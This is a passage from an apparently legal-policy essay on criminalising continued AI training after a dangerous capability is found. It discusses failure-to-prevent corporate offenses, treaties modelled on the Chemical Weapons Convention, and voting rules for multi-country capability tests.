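All these laws and bills define what a developer must do or avoid. In August 2026, Darryl Slabe instead proposed a corporate offense of failure to prevent. Britain has used such offenses since the Bribery Act 2010. If someone working on a company's behalf pays a bribe to benefit it, the company is guilty unless it can show it had adequate procedures to stop bribery. Since September 2025, a similar offense has covered large organizations that fail to prevent fraud.

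This form of offense is most promising for AI if the company must prevent its own people from continuing training or deployment after a dangerous capability is found. A duty to prevent *harm* would be breached only after the harm had happened, which is too late for an epidemic. A duty to prevent a *dangerous capability* would be a version of the production crime, with a defense for careful companies.

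Suppose the manager of the training run in the invented case reads the positive test on day 41 and lets the run continue in order to protect a bonus. The manager, who has authority over training, commits the post-finding offense. The company would then be guilty too, unless it could show that it had a reliable way to report positive tests to senior executives, an independent person able to halt the run, and some record of that power being used.

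This would avoid the difficult question of what the company "knew". It would also reward a developer for building a working warning system before anything went wrong, whereas good procedures are no defense under section 250 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act. The weakness, as with Diamantis's test, is that courts would have very few other frontier developers with which to compare the company's procedures.

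A failure-to-prevent offense also punishes only the company, so shareholders would pay the fine. If legislators adopted only this offense, executives would have less reason to worry than they do under the Italian article.

### Treaties that require national crimes

A company facing criminal penalties in one country could train its model in another. Treaties can reduce that problem by requiring each member state to create the same crime. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass criminal laws prohibiting people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do. The state must also apply those laws to its citizens abroad and help other members with investigations.

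The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each country set its own penalties and procedures, and these vary. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996, for example, allows life imprisonment. In 2003, six years after the treaty took effect, its members adopted an action plan because many of them still lacked adequate laws.

Copying a treaty's broad language into a criminal statute can also lead to prosecutions that lawmakers did not clearly intend. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, because its wording covered almost any harmful chemical. In 2014, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed her conviction because Congress had not clearly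 intended the law to reach an ordinary local assault. An AI treaty that banned "dangerous capabilities" without listing them precisely would invite similar cases.

But a precise list goes out of date. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, and the amendment adding such agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list took effect in June 2020. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the treaty also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A similar ban based on intention would miss nearly all general-purpose AI models, because developers usually build them for lawful reasons.

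National laws that list different dangerous capabilities would leave gaps. If one country lists both biological and hacking capabilities and another lists only biological ones, a company that finds a hacking capability in the first country could continue training in the second. The first country could still prosecute its own citizens, but extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A treaty should therefore set a minimum list that every member must adopt, and allow each member to add more.

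Even countries with identical lists could get conflicting results if they used different tests. Suppose five countries test the same model independently, with the error rates assumed earlier (80% sensitivity and 10% false positives). The treaty would then have to specify how many positive results count as a finding.

| Rule for a finding | Chance of catching a model that has the capability | Chance of wrongly catching one that does not |
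|---|---|---|
| One of five countries is enough | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| Three of five must agree | 94% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 33% | 0.001% |

Four in ten harmless models will be banned if any one country can bind the rest, and two-thirds of dangerous models will not be banned if every country must agree. A majority rule does much better than either, but its advantage shrinks if the countries' tests share the same flaws.

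Governments may also report false findings on purpose. A state that wanted to delay a foreign competitor could announce that the competitor's model had a listed capability and keep the evidence secret, citing national security. It might also test its own developer's model less strictly. If a treaty made every national finding binding, any member could use false findings to delay companies in other member states.

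The compute limit in the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence avoids these disputes, because 10^24 FLOP is the same in every country. A treaty could use such a limit to decide which training runs need international inspection, and use capability findings to decide what happens next. If one country's test found a dangerous capability, the developer would have to pause briefly and let inspectors from other members repeat the test. The duty to prosecute people who continued would begin only after a majority had confirmed the result.
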